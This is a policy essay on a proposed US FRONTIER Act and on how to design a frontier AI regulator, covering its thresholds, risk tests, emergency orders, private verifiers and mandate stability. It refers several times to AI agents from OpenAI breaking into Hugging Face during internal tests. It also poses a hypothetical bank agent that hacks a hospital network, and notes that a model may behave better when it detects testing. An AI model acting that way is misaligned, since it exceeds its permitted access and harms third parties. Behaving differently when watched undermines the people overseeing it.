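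| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The incident rule would close one of the gaps that OpenAI's agents exposed when they broke into Hugging Face. Unlike California's law, the bill covers any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours of having good reason to believe its models were responsible.

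The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write most of the important rules, including minimum standards for safety frameworks and the conditions for licensing verifiers. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the rules would be due by 28 August. In that time the Secretary would have to find an Under Secretary, who would then have to hire staff, publish proposals, consider public comments and issue final rules. A short deadline guards against coalitional drift, but a new office with no dedicated funding may have to rely on the companies it regulates for much of its expertise.

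The largest developers need not hire a verifier until at least a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take on the work. Missing the licensing deadline would therefore delay the bill's most demanding duty. An Under Secretary who never licensed a verifier could keep that duty from ever taking effect, without Congress amending the law.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. The bill requires a review at least every two years to decide whether they should be raised.

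Raising the thresholds would sometimes make sense. As computer chips get cheaper, more companies will use more than 10²⁶ operations on models that are no longer remarkable, and inspecting them all would waste effort. Inflation will also bring more companies over the revenue and spending thresholds.

Better training methods reduce the computing power a developer needs to build a model with a given ability. Suppose they halve the amount needed every year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2027 is well above the threshold. By 2030, another developer could build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is half the threshold, so the law would not apply to it.

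The bill requires the Under Secretary to set the thresholds where they best capture the models that present catastrophic risk, and to account for improvements in efficiency. But when those improvements make a lower threshold necessary, the Under Secretary would have no power to set one, and only Congress could correct the figure. This is policy drift, and the bill could prevent most of it by letting the Under Secretary lower the thresholds as well as raise them.

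Like California's revenue threshold, the money tests can miss a developer that spends heavily but earns little. A developer must meet both tests to move up a tier, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI in three years but earned only $40 million would need neither a safety framework nor a verifier.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

A verifier would have to judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. As in California's law, a catastrophe means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

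For example, suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year, and a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. The benefits are larger, so the safeguards are acceptable.

Now suppose that another $100 million of safeguards would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000. They would prevent $9 billion of expected harm each year, far more than they cost. But the developer would not need to buy them, because its model already passes. The test compares total benefits with total risk, not the benefit of each additional safeguard with its cost. British nuclear operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which would normally require a safeguard this cheap.

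The risk the test allows would also grow with the industry. At $50 billion of benefits, the test allows almost a 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe each year. If the model becomes more useful and its benefits reach $200 billion, the test allows almost 1 in 50, which is four times the risk, without anyone having voted for the increase.

Officials could also shift the standard. The bill does not list which benefits count, so one Under Secretary might include only medical advances and lower prices, and the next might add military advantage over China. The chance of catastrophe is even harder to estimate. If the true figure in the example were 1 in 100, the expected harm would be $100 billion and the AI model would fail, but no verifier can reliably distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000 for something that has never happened. A developer can easily show its sales figures. In the multitask model, the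 same imbalance shifts effort from safety to more visible goals.

There is a good argument for counting benefits, since a regulator that ignored them might block a model that could save many lives through medical research. But Congress could count benefits and still require every safeguard clearly worth its cost.

### Who could stop a model

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". No American official clearly has this power today. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but need not follow the advice.

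In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order without warning the developer. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within another 30 days. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

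The definition of catastrophe is hard to meet. The Hugging Face break-in caused no known deaths or injuries, and a Secretary who wanted to halt OpenAI's tests would have needed evidence that something far worse was about to happen.

Having one named decision-maker avoids the confusion that slowed the rescue of Northern Rock, but the choice of the Commerce Secretary is more questionable. The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business, so the Secretary would have something close to a dual mandate. The president could also dismiss a Secretary who stopped a favoured company's model, or one who refused to stop a rival's.

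Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, so a company might lose several weeks to an unjustified order. Gorsuch raised a similar concern in *Slaughter*, describing how a business out of favour with the White House might face several agencies at once. The bill limits this danger by requiring the Secretary to send every order to Congress within three days and by barring any other official, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

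### What would happen to state laws

The bill would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, and enforce general laws. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive developers' reports and sue under the federal law. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait.

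The word "new" could cause years of litigation. It might mean that laws already in force stay in force, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

If the clause does cover them, state duties would end before the federal ones began. The bill sets no delay for this clause, so state duties would end as soon as the bill became law. Developers would then have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California could no longer require a safety framework from that day, and developers would not have to publish a federal one until March 2028. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

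### Rival plans and rival committees

Anthropic has circulated its own, weaker bill, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from a hostile president better than the House bill does. It could also delay an urgent shutdown, because the government would have to prove its case first. The draft would override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

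The committee system in Congress complicates any plan for a regulator. Each House committee has authority over certain subjects, so a bill that covers several subjects may need several committees to cooperate, and any of them can delay it. An earlier AI package was split into 11 bills because of committee jurisdiction. Smaller bills are easier for a single committee to handle, but Congress might pass the bill that gives a regulator its duties without passing the one that pays for its staff.

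A select committee could consider AI as a whole. The incoming committee leaders who lobbied against one had an interest in keeping their authority, but they could also argue that their staff already know the industries and agencies involved. A select committee would face its own disputes over jurisdiction, since AI now affects defence, health, finance and most other areas Congress handles.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

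### Private verifiers

The bill relies heavily on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess the largest developers. The idea comes from a proposal for "regulatory markets" by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argued that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. Under their plan, the government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods.

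Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in Trump's White House, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that joined would receive some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

*Slaughter* may have given private verifiers another advantage, since the president cannot dismiss them. The bill would let the Under Secretary revoke a verifier's licence, but only on particular findings, such as a misleading plan or a loss of independence from the AI industry. A verifier might therefore be freer than any federal official to report that a politically favoured company's model was dangerous.

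Under the bill, a verifier would have access to a developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommended fixes, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

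### Would the verifiers be tough enough?

The developer would choose and pay its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

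A judgement about catastrophic risk is much harder to recheck than a smokestack reading, so an AI verifier would have more room to be lenient. It would also have very few possible clients. If six developers were large enough to need a verifier and three verifiers shared them equally, a verifier that lost one client would lose half its business.

The bill includes several safeguards against this. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to check their findings. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether verifiers were actually independent. But developers would still choose their own verifiers. The bill also bans tying an auditor's fee to the results of the yearly compliance audit, but leaves the equivalent rules for verifiers to the Under Secretary. Assigning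 verifiers at random and paying them from a central fund, as in Gujarat, would address the problem more directly, but would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted.

A verifier could lose its licence if it approved models whose safeguards turned out to be inadequate, but this threat works only if someone discovers the failure. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might keep a clean record for many years, and the Under Secretary would need skilled staff to detect its mistakes earlier. With only two or three verifiers, the Under Secretary might also hesitate to close one and leave its clients without a verifier.

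Lawsuits would add little pressure on licensed verifiers, because the bill makes them immune from claims over a catastrophe. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some immunity may be necessary, since few firms would risk bankruptcy by certifying a technology that might kill thousands of people. But victims could not hold a verifier liable for mere carelessness, and very often the regulator would not know about it.

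Private verification can also make it unclear who is responsible for safety. After an accident, the developer could point to its verifier's approval, and the verifier could point to the methods the Under Secretary had approved. The bill requires a named person at the verifier to sign each report, which makes responsibility slightly clearer. An Under Secretary who mostly read verifiers' reports could also lack detailed knowledge of the AI systems, just as the Federal Aviation Administration lost some of its detailed knowledge of aircraft designs by relying on Boeing's employees.

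The bill is also unclear about what happens when a developer rejects a verifier's advice. It would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but it sets no penalty for a developer that responds on time and declines to make the recommended fix. The Under Secretary's rules might make some fixes compulsory. Otherwise, the government's main option would be an emergency order, which it could issue only when catastrophe was imminent.

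## What would keep an AI regulator's mandate stable and its authority clear?

Since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling, Congress probably cannot stop a president from dismissing the head of an AI regulator. It can still decide what the regulator must prioritize, how precisely to word its duties, who may change them and which other bodies share its work. These choices cannot stop a president and Congress from changing the mandate together, and perhaps nothing should, but they can make it harder to change the mandate without anyone noticing.

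### Safety alone, safety first or equal goals

A regulator whose only goal is safety has no reason to move its staff to more visible work on growth, but it may ignore the harm that delay causes. In *New rules?*, a report for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, Smakman and Davies (2024) argue that adding goals such as innovation can weaken safety work without bringing the public much benefit. They studied British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions, relying heavily on interviews.

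One of their examples shows how a new goal can affect technical work. NICE, the body that decides which medicines the health service should buy, compares a drug's price with the extra years of healthy life it provides. This comparison requires value judgements, so a change in official goals can change the result even if the formula stays the same.

Smakman and Davies also report that about two-thirds of drugs given faster approval work no better than existing ones, and that these drugs have more safety problems. This is better evidence about the effects of faster approval than about the effects of growth objectives. American regulators began accelerated approval in 1992 largely because AIDS patients demanded it. The British medicines regulator also depends mostly on industry fees, which could push it to approve drugs faster whatever its statute requires.

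British financial law tries to limit the influence of a growth goal by ranking it. The regulators' primary objectives come first, followed by secondary objectives, general principles and finally ministers' letters. But a strict ranking can produce odd results. Suppose a medical AI model would save 100 lives a month, and another month of tests would cut the chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 0.9 in 1,000. On average, the tests would save one life and the delay would lead to 100 deaths. A regulator that always put protection from AI accidents first would have to wait, and might have to wait again if it thought of another test.

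If the tests would instead cut the chance from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000, they would save 190 lives on average and the delay would be worthwhile. A regulator whose goals rank equally could still allow the model's release on grounds of growth. The law can separate the two cases by letting the regulator pursue benefits only where this does not materially weaken protection. The word "materially" leaves some discretion, but the regulator would at least have to defend its decision on safety grounds.

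### Why promotion might buy cooperation

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) recommends a dual mandate for an international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and also helps countries use nuclear technology. The AI agency would set safety standards and monitor compliance, but also promote research and share the benefits of frontier AI.

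An international agency needs to offer governments a benefit for joining because it cannot force them to join. Suppose inspections would make a country lose money and secrecy it values at 5 units, while its own membership would make the world safer, which it values at 2 units. It would stay out and still enjoy whatever safety the other members produced. If membership also brought advanced chips worth 4 units, the country would gain 1 unit by joining.

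The IAEA had 178 members by Belfield's count, and its inspections began with research and small power reactors and became much more intrusive. But benefits may not keep a determined government in the agency. North Korea left in 1994 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Sharing AI is also riskier than sharing nuclear power in one respect, because a power station can't be used as a bomb, but a model that helps a hospital design drugs might also help someone design a virus.

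Even in Belfield's plan, the most valuable reward, access to chips, could come from outside the agency. Countries that make or export chips would sign a separate agreement to sell them only to countries that met the agency's standards, so the agency's inspectors could concentrate on safety. The plan assumes that frontier AI will keep needing huge amounts of computing power, and Belfield accepts that better training methods would weaken the plan.

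A national regulator has much less need to offer companies help in return for cooperation, because it can fine a company that refuses an inspection. A testing institute without legal powers, such as the American or British one, is the exception. Companies may be more willing to give it their models if it also helps them, which makes a dual mandate tempting. A legal right to test models would remove most of that temptation.

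### Broad principles or fixed thresholds

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses speed limits to explain the choice legislators face between rules and principles for AI. A limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, and an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. Drivers and courts can apply the rule easily, but 70 may be too fast in fog. The principle adapts to fog, but drivers have to guess what a police officer will consider reasonable.

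Their advice differs between safety practices, as these examples from the nine they examined illustrate.

| Practice | Suggested wording | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting information about models | Specific | Governments know what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Protecting models from theft | In between | Security agencies know a lot about theft, but less about attacks peculiar to AI |
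| Testing for dangerous abilities | Broad | Methods are new, and developers know best how to bring out a model's abilities |
| Screening training data | Broad | Researchers do not fully understand which data create risks |

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, supervising developers closely, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. They suggest some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. The advice assumes, among other things, that regulators can judge a company's safety plan before they know enough to write one. If legislators provide the principles but not the money for skilled staff, companies will in practice decide what the principles mean.

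The history of American steamboats illustrates that danger. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, an article in the Washington University Law Review, recounts that Congress passed a safety law in 1838 after a boiler explosion killed about 150 people. The law required "suitable" lifeboats without defining the word, and local judges appointed the inspectors. In 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died.

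Congress responded within weeks with detailed rules on boilers, lifeboats and crew licences. But precise rules were not enough without competent people to apply them. Enforcement stayed local, and in 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded and with a poorly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi, killing an estimated 1,700 people. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* credits the central inspection service that Congress created in 1871 with making enforcement consistent.

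Rules also go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Analysts projected that this much computation would cost about $155 million in 2024 but only $31 million in 2029. A state agency could have adjusted the computing threshold but could not have lowered the cost threshold, so the law would have stopped covering models as training became cheaper. The federal FRONTIER Act has a similar fault, because its thresholds can only rise.

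An earlier draft of SB 1047 solved this better by also covering any model expected to perform as well as one above the computing threshold, but legislators removed the clause under pressure from industry. Developers can reasonably object that such wording leaves them unsure whether the law applies to them. A regulator could answer much of that objection by publicly naming each additional model and giving reasons that a court could review.

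### Making changes visible

Legislators have several ways to expose mandate drift, but opponents of a regulator could turn each of them against it.

| Device | What outsiders would learn | How someone could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Whether the law still fits the technology | A government appoints reviewers who want weaker rules |
| Sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it | Whether legislators still support the law | Opponents block renewal |
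| Duty to publish trade-offs | What the regulator gave up to meet another goal | Companies use each statement as grounds for a lawsuit |
| Public ministerial directions | What the government asked for | Ministers gain a formal way to give orders |
| Outside auditor | Whether the regulator's work matches its duties | An auditor who measures only speed rewards haste |

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 is a good precedent for scheduled reviews. An independent committee, made up mostly of academic experts, reports every year on the government's progress. Its advice helped change the 2050 target from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero while leaving the rest of the Act in place. Smakman and Davies add that political agreement on climate policy has since broken down, and a report cannot force a government to act, though it does make inaction harder to hide. For AI, the law should require reviewers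 to consider tightening the rules as well as loosening them.

Sunset clauses are more dangerous because they can end a regulator's authority even when few legislators want that. Supporters want these clauses to make legislators reconsider old laws. But in July 2023 the US government lost its power to inspect security at high-risk chemical plants because the law behind it expired. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew the law, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate.

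Putting the expiry date on an exemption is safer. Congress has had to vote repeatedly to keep the Federal Aviation Administration from making most safety rules for space passengers, because the ban expires if Congress does nothing. A federal law that displaced state AI laws could work the same way, and the states would recover their powers unless Congress renewed it.

A duty to publish trade-offs would have required the imaginary Drone Authority to announce that it was moving thirty inspectors from crash investigation to licensing, and to explain what work they would stop doing. The chair moved them after a minister asked for faster decisions in a public letter, but the effect on safety was not made public. To limit lawsuits, legislators could let courts enforce the duty to publish without letting them review the merits of every staff transfer.

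Public directions deal with the other half of that problem. The government acted without them in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to cut off access to its latest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to restrict its next one. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. The government may have had good security reasons, but outsiders could not tell what standard it had applied or what the companies had promised.

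A formal power to direct a regulator can be too broad. The British government once proposed letting the Treasury make, change or cancel financial regulators' rules, and dropped the idea after Parliament examined it. A narrower law could limit ministers to setting general priorities and forbid instructions about a particular company. Secret material could go to a legislative committee.

In 2024, the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee proposed an outside auditor, the Office for Regulatory Performance, that would report to Parliament on how well regulators work. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report on private verifiers, and that office could also examine the regulator.

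An auditor will do harm if it counts only what is easy to count. One solution is to plant faults and see whether officials find them. In 2015, undercover government testers reportedly got mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. An auditor could similarly give an AI regulator a developer's safety report with a serious flaw hidden in it. This would reveal poor safety work before an accident happened.

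### One agency, a hub or a lead regulator

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create one expert agency for AI, competition between technology companies and data protection. They compare the present mixture of old laws and quick fixes to badly maintained software, in which each new feature takes more work to add than the last. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, sketches a similar five-member body, which would report on AI's dangers within 90 days and could issue emergency orders. He doubts that Congress could make it independent, but suggests that a president might publicly promise not to dismiss its members without cause. No one could enforce this promise, though breaking it would do the president some political damage.

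A single agency makes it clear who is responsible, but gives one government a great deal of power over a few companies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that a central regulator could demand that spies get secret access to models, or punish laboratories that fell out of political favour. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control.

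In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body modeled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to a government agency, and that AI does not yet have such laws or such an agency.

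Such a body could also drift without any change to its rules. FINRA's board, for example, must have more public members than industry members. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift as a result. It proposes separating the people who define safety from those who test for it, and keeping industry from funding the work of defining it.

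Many governments have instead chosen a hub model, in which existing regulators continue to oversee their own fields and a central unit gives them technical help. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 144 public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI, of which only nine were dedicated AI regulators. The hub model makes sense for regulating uses of AI, because a medicines regulator knows more about hospitals than an AI agency would. A central unit can also attract scarce experts. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

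However, a hub may find a danger and have no power to act on it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that eleven of the twenty jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or similar body, but found none with a named duty to monitor breaches of the law's prohibitions. Legislators could require a regulator to answer the hub's warnings within a fixed time. That would not help with a model that no company had put into a product, because it might fall outside every sector regulator's authority.

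A third design, used in British competition law, gives several regulators the same powers but puts one of them in charge. Ofcom, Ofgem and other sector regulators can enforce competition law in their industries, but only one body handles a case at a time, and since 2014 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to take over a case. Before then, the sector regulators had seldom used their competition powers, which suggests that shared powers can go unused if nobody is clearly responsible for them.

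For frontier AI, this third design looks the most promising. The lead agency would supervise how developers build, test and secure models, and sector regulators would supervise how hospitals or banks use them. There would still be some friction over accidents that involved both a model and its use. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no American official clearly had the power to stop the tests. A lead agency would have that power, and it wouldn't need to learn banking and medicine.

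### Approving models like medicines

Some legislators want a regulator to examine AI models before release. Representative Josh Gottheimer favours mandatory government review of the most advanced models, according to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell proposes independent audits before release. People often compare such plans to drug licensing.

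*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes drug licensing as compulsory testing combined with a veto. A company tests a drug on animals and then in several stages of human trials, sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and may not sell the drug unless the agency approves. The veto gives the company a reason to test more thoroughly than it otherwise would. A company with other drugs in development also wants to keep the FDA's trust.

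Drug testing works partly because doctors know roughly what can go wrong. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. An AI developer can run a million tests cheaply, but they won't reveal the danger if none resembles the situation in which the model is dangerous. Banks passed stress tests before the 2008 crisis because the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere.

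Drugs are also easier to define than AI models. A molecule stays the same after approval, but developers and customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, which makes it hard to say when it needs a new licence. An unreleased model can also cause harm in ways that an unapproved drug on a laboratory shelf cannot, because thieves can copy it and its own developer may use it every day. A veto on sales would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal tests.

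Some conditions are more favourable. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and cloud providers can often see when someone uses enough computing power to do so. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation, and point out that the FDA took decades to develop. In 1906 Congress gave it power over unsafe drugs already on sale. In 1938 Congress added review before sale, and in 1962 a requirement for proof of effectiveness.

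*Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests adding something to AI regulation wherever an analogy fails. Here that would mean checking models before internal use as well as before sale, and continuing to test them afterwards. Even the FDA struggles to get follow-up testing done. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. An AI licence could expire if the developer failed to deliver the tests it had promised.

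### A sample mandate and three tests

Suppose a country sets up a Frontier AI Authority with the following mandate.

1. The Authority's primary objective is to protect the public from severe harm by frontier AI models, whether a developer is training them, using them internally or supplying them to others.
2. Its secondary objective is to avoid unnecessary delay to useful models. It may pursue this objective only where doing so does not materially weaken protection.
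3. A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or any other model that the Authority names, with published reasons, as capable of comparable harm. The Authority may raise or lower the number.
4. The Authority leads the response to any incident involving a frontier model. It may suspend a model for up to 14 days, subject to review by a court. Other regulators keep their powers and must share evidence.
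5. Ministers may direct the Authority only on general priorities and only in public. Each direction lapses after a year.
6. The Authority must publish every three months how it divides its staff between its objectives. An outside auditor must review its work and this mandate every two years.

The first test is a jump in capability. Suppose a small laboratory uses a better training method to build a model that is unusually good at designing viruses, with only 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The model falls below the threshold, but the Authority can name it under the third paragraph and then lower the threshold to cover similar models. The mandate fails if the laboratory has no duty to report the model and the Authority never learns of it. Legislators should require any developer whose own tests reveal such an ability to tell the Authority, whatever the model's size.

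The second test is a change of government. A new president dismisses the Authority's head and wants models approved twice as fast. The new head can interpret "materially" generously and move half the safety staff to approvals. The mandate cannot prevent this, but the staffing figures would reveal the move within three months. The president could not put speed above safety without a new law. The fifth paragraph would not cover a private phone call from the White House, so the published figures matter more than the published directions. A president who wanted stricter safety could use the same powers, which is a fair result of an election.

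The third test is an incident that crosses sectors. A bank uses a foreign company's AI agent to investigate fraud, and the agent breaks into a hospital's network while following a suspicious payment. Responsibility is hard to assign because the developer, the bank and the hospital each controlled part of what happened. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "many-hands problem". Under the fourth paragraph, the Authority takes charge and suspends the model, while the bank and hospital regulators investigate their own industries.

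But other hospitals may rely on the same model to read scans, so an immediate suspension could harm patients. The Authority would need to list the essential services that use each model and rehearse with their regulators beforehand. It can also order the bank to stop using the agent, but it may be unable to make the foreign developer stop running it. That would take an agreement with the developer's government.

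The mandate defines the Authority's task well by the standards of *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), but it does less well on independence, which American law now makes difficult. It also provides no money, so a legislature could pass all six paragraphs and still leave the Authority with too few engineers to decide which models to name.
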